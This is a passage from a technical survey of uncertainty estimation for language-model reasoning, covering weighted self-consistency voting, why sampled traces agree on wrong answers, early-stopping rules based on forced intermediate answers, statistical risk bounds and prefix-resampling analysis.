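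Stopping early doesn't change the winning answer, but it distorts the confidence score. If the first five traces agree, the share is 5/5, although three more traces could have disagreed and lowered it to 5/8. A simple way to correct for a small number of votes is to use (v + 1) / (K + 2), where v is the number of votes for the winner and K is the number of traces sampled. This gives 0.86 for five out of five and 0.90 for eight out of eight.

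Giving some votes more weight can also reduce the number of traces needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) motivates this with the example of a model that answers a two-choice question correctly 60 percent of the time. An ordinary majority vote needs about 40 traces to be right 90 percent of the time. If right answers counted double, nine traces would be enough, because four right votes would outweigh five wrong ones.

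In practice nobody knows which votes deserve double weight, so their method asks the model. After each trace, it appends a request to rate the answer 0 or 1 and reads the probability of "1" as the confidence cᵢ. The weight of trace i is

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. A very large T makes the weights equal, while a T near zero leaves only the most confident trace. The researchers chose T for each model using a tenth of the questions. The rating adds about 20 tokens to read and one to generate, which is little compared with a trace of several hundred tokens.

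Across nine models and four datasets, weighted voting with ten traces was on average as accurate as ordinary voting with 18.6, a 46 percent reduction in traces. When both methods used ten traces, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1 percent in relative terms. Althoubi may have found that none of 280 weighted votes significantly beat an ordinary vote because his datasets were too small. They had between 83 and 500 problems each, too few to reliably detect a difference of about 1 percent, while Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions. Weighting seems to help a little, mainly when there are few traces.

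### The error that more traces cannot reduce

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the error of a vote share into two parts. Let p be the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and p̂ the share of n traces that give it. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average squared difference between the share and the truth is

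E[(p̂ − y)²] = p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

This follows from writing p̂ − y as (p̂ − p) + (p − y) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because p̂ equals p on average. The estimation error, p(1 − p)/n, is the squared standard error of the share and shrinks as n grows, while the model error, (p − y)², does not depend on n.

| Answer | Estimation error, 8 traces | Estimation error, 64 traces | Model error |
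|---|---|---|---|
| Right, p = 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.0038 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, p = 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| Wrong, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the wrong answer with p = 0.8, sampling eight times as many traces reduces the total error only from 0.66 to 0.64. When p is 1, a single trace gives the exact share, but the error is as large as possible because the answer is wrong.

The term "model error" is slightly misleading, because this error can be above zero even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If a model gives its answers with probability 0.7 and 70 percent of them are right, the average model error is still 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. The formula shows how much sampling can reduce the error, but not whether the model's underlying probabilities are well calibrated. It also applies to an answer chosen in advance, so it leaves out the upward bias in the winning answer's share.

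Zhou, Tan and colleagues use token probabilities instead of counting to reduce the estimation error faster. They add up the probabilities of the distinct traces that reach an answer, and they discard traces with very low probability. Token probabilities show how probable a trace is after one draw, while counting needs many. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method matched the best result of an ordinary vote on four mathematics datasets using 50 to 71 percent fewer traces. Without the discarding step, it needed no fewer traces than the vote on two of the four. Their theory predicts this, because the advantage over counting shrinks when the probabilities are very small, as they are for long traces.

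### Why traces agree on a wrong answer

A unanimous error is a wrong answer on which all traces agree. The traces are sampled independently but from the same model and prompt, so a misconception in the training data affects all of them in the same way.

A misreading of the question can also make every trace agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the question asks for the price of a 100-dollar coat after a cut of 20 percent followed by a rise of 20 percent. If the model calculates both percentages from the original price in every trace, all the traces end at 100 instead of 96, though their wording may differ and their arithmetic may be correct. A committed failure, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early, produces a unanimous error when the model settles on the same approach in every trace.

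Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a stable preference of this kind. For each question, they used other runs to estimate how often a model picks each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. For the GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 59 to 78 percent on AIME.

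The GPT-4.1 answers came from Ding's study, in which 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts. Differences between the prompts may explain the rest of the agreement, but Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the data collection.

If traces agree because the model consistently favors one answer, sampling more of them only measures that preference more precisely. When the favored answer is wrong, voting can lower accuracy. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single trace is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over many traces is almost never right. Althoubi cites *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), in which voting reduced accuracy on 57 percent of GPQA-Diamond questions for one small model and on 66 percent for another.

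The vote share cannot rank unanimous answers, because they all have a share of 1 and an entropy of 0, so AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are unanimous and 12 of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold keeps all 60, so the selective risk cannot go below 20 percent.

How often samples agree on a wrong answer depends on the model and the questions. When Ding tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, at least 80 percent of the samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Ding warns that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which inflates the 48 percent figure. GPT-4.1 also lacks reasoning training, so the rate may differ for reasoning models.

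Stronger models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors can be just as uniform across samples. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models questions from the American law school admission test and sampled five answers to each. When a frontier model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers to 1,037 questions. Small models gave the same answer all five times on 35 to 45 percent of questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 points.

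*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not measure what fraction of all errors falls among the high-agreement answers. This differs from the error rate among those answers, and a tester can report both. If the 100 questions above produced 30 errors, 12 of them unanimous, checking for agreement would miss 40 percent of the errors, and 20 percent of the unanimous answers would be wrong.

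Larger models can repeat the same wrong answer across samples on as many questions as smaller models do. Tan and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent when the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. On science questions, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew to 70 billion parameters or more, while the number of other errors fell sharply.

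Semantic entropy has a low AUROC on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since these errors have the lowest possible entropy. The results for methods that don't compare samples are more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.819 on varying errors and 0.633 on self-consistent ones. For a classifier trained on the model's hidden states, using labelled answers from another dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.729. Adding a classifier that used a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.829.

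A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B. Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models were wrong on 14 of the science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options, whereas the larger Llama model may have correctly answered many of the questions Qwen missed.

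### Reasoning, training and the variety of answers

Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the same question's samples are identical. If nₐ of the n wrong samples give the answer a, the index is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the multiplication example, the wrong answers are 398, 398 and 418, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33.

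Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which kept the weights the same. Reasoning raised the index in all ten pairings of model and dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.509, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. The result also held for the subset of problems on which each mode made at least two errors.

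Agreement still worked well on those problems, with an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37 to 14 percent, averaged over the ten comparisons. The two effects roughly cancelled in the gain from voting on the mathematics problems, where eight votes removed about a quarter of single-sample errors with or without reasoning.

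Post-training can reduce variety too. A model that reinforcement learning has pushed towards a single response will also tend to repeat itself when it is wrong. Raising the temperature makes the traces differ more, but they may differ in wording and still share the same misreading. A high temperature also adds random mistakes. Zhou, Tan and colleagues note that ordinary voting may get worse at high temperatures because the estimation error grows.

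### Ambiguous questions and faulty counts

Agreement can be low even when every answer is correct. Some requests, such as naming a prime number, have many right answers. An ambiguous question such as "When did the war end?" may get 1918 in some traces and 1945 in others, each correct for a different war. Showing the user the competing answers can reveal the ambiguity, which the agreement score alone cannot do.

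Faulty merging can create disagreement or hide it. If a program treats "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" as three answers, the most common answer may have a vote share of only 0.375 even though all eight results are equivalent. If the program keeps only the number, it will merge "12 metres" with "12 feet". In Althoubi's data, responses that the grader could not match to an option made one model seem to give 20 different answers on a four-option test. The number dropped to four when he excluded them. Some models produce more of these responses than others, which also distorts comparisons between models.

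Traces without an answer need a fixed rule. If three of eight traces hit the token limit and the other five give 408, the share for 408 is 0.625 among all traces and 1 among those with an answer. Ties also need a rule, since Zhang and colleagues found them in 7.5 percent of the AIME votes even with 50 samples per question. A random choice is safer than always choosing the smallest number, which would favour small answers.

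In multiple-choice tests, traces may agree on a letter because of its position. Ding put the options of 48 science questions in different orders and took 50 samples for each order. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 35 percent of questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 56 percent with GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15 percent of the time, whichever option was listed there. A user can avoid this problem by shuffling the options for each trace and counting votes by content instead of letter.

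### The objection that agreement measures only consistency

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups without labels that show which group is correct. They conclude that these methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not whether they are true. In an example from their slides, a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times, and the user trusts the answer because it looks confident.

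Unlike semantic entropy, which clusters answers explicitly, graph-based methods cluster them indirectly by measuring the similarity of every pair. Let W be the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The uncertainty is Σ max(0, 1 − λ), summed over the eigenvalues λ of I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). If the answers form two groups, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between them, the sum is 2. When the groups are less distinct, the sum is a fractional number of meanings.

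Chen and colleagues also class P(True) as clustering. This is less convincing because P(True) scores a single answer and doesn't compare samples. Their evidence is that hidden states with high and low P(True) form separate groups. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so some separation is expected.

They also show that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. On one set of science questions, they compared the 10 percent most uncertain under semantic entropy with the 10 percent most uncertain under a graph-based method. Of the questions on either list, 13.4 percent were on both. For two random lists, that figure would be about 5 percent, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but not by much.

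Their central point is correct for the vote share, which depends only on the counts. Eight traces that end in Sydney get the same score as eight that end in Canberra. But a method that uses no labels can still indicate whether answers are correct, and researchers can test this with labelled answers. Matta and colleagues, for example, found that agreement ranked answers to short factual questions well.

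Chen and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate such averages and that agreement misses the most dangerous errors, which the model repeats across samples. The strength of this response depends on how often unanimous answers are wrong, which varies widely. An operator can estimate this rate from labelled questions similar to those the system will face.

Another defence is that uncertainty should describe what the model believes, so a firm false belief should get a high confidence score. Chen and colleagues accept this for research, but they argue that users of a deployed system need to know whether the answer is right. That seems reasonable, and AUROC already measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

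They recommend several changes to testing, including reporting how many errors a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of right answers. They also recommend reporting AUROC over a range of temperatures instead of only the best one, since agreement is always perfect near temperature zero and AUROC then falls to 0.5.

They also suggest conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. A method that often assigns high confidence to wrong answers needs larger sets to reach that rate. However, a set built from sampled answers can't include the right answer if no trace produced it. If every trace ends with the answer Sydney, for example, the set can't include Canberra.

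When answers are unanimous, rescaling on labelled data can lower the reported confidence to match their observed accuracy, but it does not show which answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues favour methods trained on correctness labels, but the trained classifiers that Tan and colleagues tested also did worse on self-consistent errors. Their proposal to split answers into single claims and check each one against search results, databases or a proof checker is more promising for these errors, because the evidence comes from outside the model. It takes more work and only helps with claims that an outside source can settle.

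## Interrupting a trace to ask for an answer

A forced answer takes far fewer new tokens than another complete trace. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose cut points in the trace, such as every 128 tokens or every paragraph break.
2. At each cut point, copy the question and the trace so far.
3. Add the marker that ends the reasoning, then a cue such as "The final answer is".
4. Let the model write greedily until the first line break, and record the answer and its token probabilities.
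5. Discard the copy, and let the original trace continue from the cut, unchanged.

Stopping generation at the line break keeps the forced answer short. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) reports average lengths of 4 to 11 tokens with this rule. Without it, some models went on to explain their answers, averaging up to 43 tokens.

For 17 × 24, a run might look like this:

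| Cut point | Forced answer | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 398 | 0.31 |
| After "17 × 20 = 340" | 418 | 0.46 |
| After "17 × 4 = 68" | 408 | 0.93 |
| After "340 + 68 = 408" | 408 | 0.99 |
| After "Check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17" | 408 | 0.99 |

Dong and colleagues report a run of Qwen3-32B on a question about two people whose ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add to 162. The question asks how old the older, Allen, will be in ten years, and the right answer is 109. After 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the forced answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. Allen is 99 now, so the first two answers leave out the last step, adding ten years. A rule that stops at two identical answers in a row would have returned 99.

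### Stopping rules built on forced answers

Researchers developed most of these methods to save tokens. The methods check the forced answers as the model reasons, and end the reasoning early once some signal suggests that the answer is ready.

DEER (dynamic early exit in reasoning) uses the probability of the forced answer to decide when to stop reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) says that DEER prompts the model for an answer where the reasoning may change direction, for example at the word "wait". DEER calculates confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If a model writes 408 one digit at a time with probabilities 0.99, 0.60 and 0.95, the confidence is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.95, the model would keep reasoning.

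Other rules stop the trace when the same answer comes up several times in a row. Liu and Wang's answer convergence method stops when consecutive forced answers agree. Dynasor inserts a cue every 32, 64 or 128 tokens that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". By default, its released version stops after three identical answers in a row, provided none comes with a hedge such as "wait". Lee, Han and Kim (2026) compute a repetition score in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* by counting how many times in a row the latest answer has appeared, capping the count at 8 and dividing by 8.

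A rule called EAT, for "entropy after think", needs only the probabilities for the first token after the reasoning is closed. It computes their entropy at each cut point and ends the reasoning when the entropy has nearly stopped changing. By then, the model may strongly favor one answer, or its probability may still be split among several. Different answers can also share a first token. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, 408 and 418 both start with 4, so the entropy can be close to zero while both answers are still likely.

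Confidence Leaps, by Tikhonov and colleagues, looks for an abrupt rise in the answer's probability, like the one from 0.46 to 0.93 in the multiplication example. The jump may mark the step that solved the problem. But if a model already gives an easy answer a high probability before it starts reasoning, there may be no jump.

Some methods combine signals. TRACE, from Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, looks at the last k forced answers and gives each distinct answer a the score

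S(a) = α × (share of the k answers equal to a) + (1 − α) × (average confidence when the answer was a)

Suppose four of the last five answers are 408, with an average confidence of 0.88. With α = 0.5, the score for 408 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84. The model stops reasoning when the highest score passes a threshold. On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, full reasoning averaged 80.5 percent accuracy. TRACE averaged 79.3 percent using 70 percent as many tokens, and DEER averaged 76.3 percent using 74 percent as many.

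### Using the same signals to score correctness

A stopping rule doesn't have to predict whether an answer is correct, because stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy if the model would have ended with a wrong answer anyway. Dong and colleagues used this idea to train LearnStop, a stopping rule with eight features, including the probability of the forced answer and how often it has repeated. The training label is 1 if either the forced answer is right or the answer after full reasoning is wrong. This label helped most where the models made many errors. On MMLU-Pro, where full reasoning was wrong on 18 to 41 percent of questions, the same classifier trained to predict correctness saved fewer tokens for all four models. But LearnStop's output can't serve as a correctness score, because a perfect version would output 1 for every question that the model would get wrong after full reasoning.

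One way to score a finished response is to compute the share of forced answers that match its final answer. In the multiplication example, three of the five match 408, so the score is 0.6. Placing the cut points at fixed percentages of the trace gives long and short traces the same number of forced answers. Scoring this way saves no tokens, because the model generates the forced answers in addition to the full response.

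A low share of matches does not always mean the model is uncertain. If a problem needs six steps of arithmetic, the model can't be expected to give the right answer after two, even when its reasoning is correct. A high share is also weaker evidence than the same share of votes among independently sampled traces. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) point out in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* that each forced answer depends on the same reasoning as the ones before it, so one early mistake can lead all the later ones to the same wrong answer.

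Mo and colleagues also examined finished traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that attempted 500 mathematics problems three times each. They forced an answer every 64 tokens. In 186 of the 1,500 traces, all the non-empty forced answers agreed, and 97.8 percent of these traces ended with the right answer. Mo and colleagues conclude that agreement at the end of a trace tracks correctness. However, complete agreement is easier to reach in a short trace on an easy problem, and the comparison does not control for length. The last five forced answers agreed in 1,205 traces, of which 90.4 percent were right. The model's overall accuracy was about 91 percent, so agreement over the last five answers did not help identify errors.

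The cue can also change the answer. Dong and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model based on Llama on school word problems. Answers forced at the end of its reasoning were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the model's own responses. This model wrote only about 150 tokens of reasoning and worked out much of the solution in its response, which the forced answer skipped. Before using forced answers as a score, a tester should check that they match the model's normal answers when the reasoning is complete.

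### How often the first signal is wrong

Many tests of these rules report only accuracy and tokens saved. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how often the signals are wrong. They ran five reasoning models on five benchmarks, forced an answer at every reasoning step, and found the first step at which each signal would have stopped the model. The confidence signal would have stopped it at the first answer with a geometric mean probability above 0.95, and the repetition signal at the third identical answer in a row. Averaged over the 25 model-benchmark pairs, the answer at that step was wrong 44 percent of the time for confidence and 64 percent for repetition.

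Some of these questions were too hard for the models even with full reasoning. The table gives average error rates over the five benchmarks for three of the models.

| Model | Full reasoning | First confident answer | First repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 35.7% | 51.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.3% | 38.5% | 58.3% |

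The DeepSeek model's first confident answer was wrong only slightly more often than its final answer, while the much stronger Qwen3 model's was wrong about twice as often as its final answer. Stopping a strong model early does more harm because the model would have corrected more of its early mistakes.

Min and colleagues found that when the model kept going after a wrong stop, it reached the right answer in 42 percent of cases for stops based on confidence and 55 percent for stops based on repetition. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that 19 percent of confidence stops and 35 percent of repetition stops would have replaced a right final answer with a wrong one.

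The complete DEER system did better than these error rates suggest. With the same DeepSeek model, it averaged 57.9 percent accuracy, against 58.0 percent for full reasoning, and used 21.5 percent fewer tokens. Answer convergence averaged 35.1 percent and Dynasor 45.9 percent. DEER probably benefits from prompting for an answer only at certain points, which gives it fewer chances to stop on a wrong one.

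Repetition may be the weaker signal because a forced answer can repeat before the model has worked anything out. The model has to write something after the cue, and it may write the same filler each time. In one trace from Mo and colleagues, the model had to find a cosine. It answered 0 at the first 27 cut points, which covered almost half the trace, but ended with the right answer, −24/25. In another, it answered "D" for more than two thirds of the trace, although the question had no lettered options.

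To test this explanation, they forced answers from identical prefixes with two different cues. If the model's answer had already been fixed, right or wrong, the wording of the cue should have made little difference. The two cues produced different answers 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the traces and 16 percent of the time in the last third. A user can run the same check by using two cues at each cut point and distrusting answers that change.

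Two people also labelled 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed but were wrong. They judged that the model had settled on a wrong answer in 25 percent of these cases and had not yet settled on any answer in 57 percent. The other 19 percent were format errors, such as the letter D. The cases all came from one model, and the rule used required only a short run of identical answers, which makes unsettled answers more common.

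Tan, He and colleagues found similar evidence when they used these signals before the model had started reasoning, to decide whether it needed to. On GPQA-Diamond, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using Dynasor's rule skipped reasoning on 53 percent of questions, and accuracy fell from 47.5 to 31.3 percent. With DEER's rule, it skipped reasoning on only 4 percent, and accuracy was 47.0 percent.

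### A search through 3,520 rules

Mo and colleagues tested whether repetition works if the rule is strict enough. They used two models, three mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds, giving 18 combinations. The model wrote one trace per problem, and they tried all 3,520 rules on the same stored traces. Each rule used between 1 and 30 recent forced answers and required 60, 80 or 100 percent of them to agree. The rules also differed in how often the model was prompted for an answer, how early it could be stopped, and whether hedged or oddly formatted answers were ignored.

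Before testing, they set three standards for the rules. Each standard limited how much accuracy a rule could lose compared with full reasoning and required a minimum saving of tokens. A rule also had to save tokens in at least 80 percent of the combinations, or 70 percent under the loosest standard. The table shows results on the problems they used to select rules, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

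| Standard | Largest loss allowed | Saving required | Smallest loss of any repetition rule with that saving | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.3 lost, 28.2% saved |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 20% | 6.2 | 1.0 lost, 29.6% saved |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 | 30% | 11.8 | 2.8 lost, 31.9% saved |

None of the 3,520 rules met any of the standards. Forty lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy, but they stopped so rarely that the best of them saved 0.2 percent of the tokens. DEER met all three standards, with a different confidence threshold for each.

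The conservative standard is stricter than it appears because it weights the 18 combinations equally, and those using AIME had only six problems each. Losing one AIME problem lowers accuracy by 16.7 points in its combination and by 0.93 points in the overall average, which is nearly the entire loss allowed. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally instead, 634 rules lost at most one point, and the best of these saved 9.1 percent, short of the required 10. On the training problems, 478 rules met the conservative standard. Of these, 364 met it again on the final test problems, but none met it on the selection problems used in between.

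The comparison with DEER is more convincing evidence against the repetition rules than their failure to meet a fixed standard. On the 2,736 traces from the training and selection problems, the best repetition rule lost 6.0 points of accuracy at a saving of 28 percent, while DEER lost 0.5. Mo and colleagues also tested whether DEER's advantage came from its choice of cut points. Counting repeated answers at those cut points did not help, and lost 3.8 points at a saving of 10 percent. Reading confidence every 64 tokens, the interval used for the repetition rules, gained 0.7 points at the same saving. DEER's better accuracy therefore came from the confidence signal and not from the choice of cut points.

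Min and colleagues, by contrast, found no confidence threshold that was both safe and efficient, possibly because they tested only thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97, on harder benchmarks. In the data from Mo and colleagues, DEER lost 5.9 points at a threshold of 0.95, 2.8 at 0.97 and 0.3 at 0.995. Small changes to a threshold near 1 matter a great deal, and a threshold that works for one model and task may fail for another.

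### Bounding the risk with labelled questions

Dong and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical test. They call a question lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but its early answer is wrong. An operator who wants to lose at most 5 percent of questions takes these steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers from the kind of work the system will do. Let the model finish each trace, and record the forced answers.
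2. Arrange the candidate rules from the most cautious to the most aggressive.
3. Count how many of the n questions the first rule loses, and call this number k.
4. Compute the probability of k or fewer losses if the true rate were 5 percent. If it is at most 0.05, certify the rule and test the next one. Otherwise, stop testing.
5. Use the certified rule that costs the least, or full reasoning if none is cheaper.

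With 100 questions, a rule passes if it has one loss, because the probability of one or none at a true loss rate of 5 percent is 0.037, but it fails with two, because the probability of two or fewer is 0.118. Even a rule with no losses needs at least 59 questions to pass, since 0.95 to the power of 58 is above 0.05.

With probability at least 95 percent, every certified rule loses no more than 5 percent of future questions. This guarantee assumes that the test questions and future questions come independently from the same distribution. When the researchers broke this assumption by moving certified rules unchanged to a different benchmark, the loss exceeded 5 percent in 18 of 44 cases, both for LearnStop and for a plain token limit. The worst loss was 50.8 percent. Most of the failures came from rules chosen on short traces and moved to tasks with long ones. Repeating the test on questions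 from the new benchmark brought the average loss below 5 percent in all 44 cases.

The guarantee does not limit how often returned answers are wrong. If full reasoning gets 40 percent of questions wrong, a certified rule may return wrong answers to as many as 45 percent. For a correctness score, an operator could use the same test but, instead of lost questions, count wrong answers that score above the acceptance threshold. This would bound the share of all questions that end in an accepted wrong answer.

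The study also compared the stopping rules with a token limit that cuts every trace at the same length. Four simple signals (confidence, entropy, repetition and a jump in confidence), certified together, saved fewer tokens than the limit in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. To keep losses below 5 percent, their thresholds had to be so strict that the model rarely stopped early. With Qwen3-32B, LearnStop, which combines signals, saved 50.6 percent of tokens on school word problems, against 33.6 percent for the limit, but 19.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, against 33.4 percent for the limit. Mo and colleagues did not compare DEER with a token limit, so its success in their study doesn't show that it would beat one.

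### A bound that needs no labelled questions

Lee and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on labelled questions, but it covers something different. Their method uses an e-process, a running total that works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets, at each paragraph of the trace, that a signal will be above its recent average. The signal s can be the repetition score, and its slow average e is updated at each step as 0.05 × s + 0.95 × the previous e. The money is then multiplied by

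1 + λ(s − e)

where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 0.5, which the method sets from earlier results. The model stops and returns its current forced answer when the money reaches 1/α. With α = 0.1, the target is 10. If s stayed 0.4 above its average and λ were 0.5, the money would grow by a factor of 1.2 per paragraph and reach 10 after 13 paragraphs.

If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, the bets don't favour the gambler. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the gambler's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often the system checks. An ordinary significance test doesn't give this guarantee when it is checked after every paragraph, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

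The assumption concerns the signal, not whether the answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer at cut after cut, the repetition score rises above its average, the gambler wins, and the model returns the wrong answer without violating the guarantee. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend adding a calibration step when an application needs a strict error rate, which again requires labelled questions.

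They tested the method on three models and four sets of mathematics problems. Full reasoning averaged 72.6 percent accuracy. Using at most 80 percent of the tokens, the e-process reached 69.0 percent and the best version of Conformal Thinking reached 68.3 percent. Conformal Thinking is an earlier method that needs labelled questions. Here it had only 50 labelled traces and used a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is much looser than the exact test described above. When Dong and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality in their own procedure, LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7 to 0.9 percent. A calibrated method with more data and a tighter test might therefore do better than this comparison suggests.

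### Classifiers on hidden states

A classifier can also assess the reasoning at a cut point without asking the model for an answer. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a model's hidden states to predict whether its intermediate answers were right. In the version Tan, He and colleagues describe, a small neural network takes the hidden state of the last token in each chunk of reasoning and outputs the probability that the intermediate answer is right. Such a classifier adds very little computation and doesn't depend on the wording of a cue, but it needs labelled answers for training and access to the model's hidden states.

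Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier of this kind on Qwen3-8B to predict when stopping is safe. Its AUROC was 0.69 on mathematics problems and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. Under the 5 percent limit on losses, it saved 14.1 percent of tokens on the mathematics problems and 18.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, while LearnStop, using forced answers, saved 25.2 and 26.0 percent. The classifier was linear and read a single layer of one model, and a stronger one might do better. It has an advantage when the server can't reuse stored text, because it needs only one forced answer, at the point where it stops. When each token the model had to reread was counted as a quarter of a generated token, the classifier still saved 9.5 percent on the mathematics problems, while LearnStop, which asked for an answer at up to 14 cut points, saved nothing.

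## Finding where in a trace the answer was settled

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when its reasoning is cut off at a chosen point. The other kind of prefix probe samples many continuations from that point, each running to a final answer, and records the distribution of answers. This uses far more tokens, but the model only has to continue text it wrote itself.

1. Cut the trace, and give the model the question and the prefix, with the reasoning left open.
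2. Sample K continuations at the usual temperature, and let each run to its final answer.
3. Record the share of continuations that end in each answer.
4. Repeat at other cut points, and look for places where the shares change.

The value of a prefix h is the chance that a continuation from it ends correctly:

V(h) = P(final answer is correct | question, h)

The probability that a partial trace will lead to the correct answer starts at the model's chance of getting the question right in a single attempt, and is 0 or 1 after the final answer. At any point in between, an operator can estimate it by sampling K continuations from that point and taking the share that end correctly. Without a reference answer, the operator can instead track the share that end in the answer the model returned.

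Suppose a model has written "17 × 20 = 340" and is about to work out 17 × 4. It writes 68 with probability 0.9, and 98 percent of the continuations from there end correctly. It writes 64 with probability 0.1, and only 5 percent of those continuations end correctly, because the model rarely corrects the error. The value before this step is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.89.

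The same averaging rule holds at every step and limits how much the value can change. A token with probability p can change the value by at most 1 − p. Over a whole sampled trace, the squared changes add up on average to V(1 − V), where V is the value at the start. If V is 0.5, the average total is 0.25, which is the total from one change of 0.5 or 25 changes of 0.1.

### Why small changes are hard to detect

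An estimated value has the same standard error as a vote share, √(V(1 − V)/K). With K = 10 continuations and a true value of V = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16. The difference between the estimates at two cut points has a standard error of about 0.22, because both estimates are noisy.

This noise hides a real change of 0.1 between two steps and produces false changes. If the value stays at 0.5, two estimates from ten continuations each will differ by 0.4 or more about 12 percent of the time. A trace with 20 cut points will therefore probably show at least one such jump even if the value never changes. For a change of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, each cut point needs 200 continuations. Ten continuations per cut point can reveal one big turning point, but they can't show which of many small steps mattered.

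### Forking Paths

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token. They generated one trace by greedy decoding. At each position, they replaced the original token with every candidate that had a probability of at least 5 percent, and sampled 30 completions for each. A second language model extracted the final answers. The researchers combined the answers at each position, giving more weight to the more probable tokens and completions.

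To find turning points, one study measured how much the spread of answers at each position differed from the spread at the start. A statistical model then divided the resulting curve into straight segments separated by sudden breaks. A trace counted as having a turning point when the data favoured at least one break over none by more than 9 to 1.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on seven tasks.

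| Task | Traces with a turning point |
|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Writing a short story with one of two endings | 7% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that chain several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

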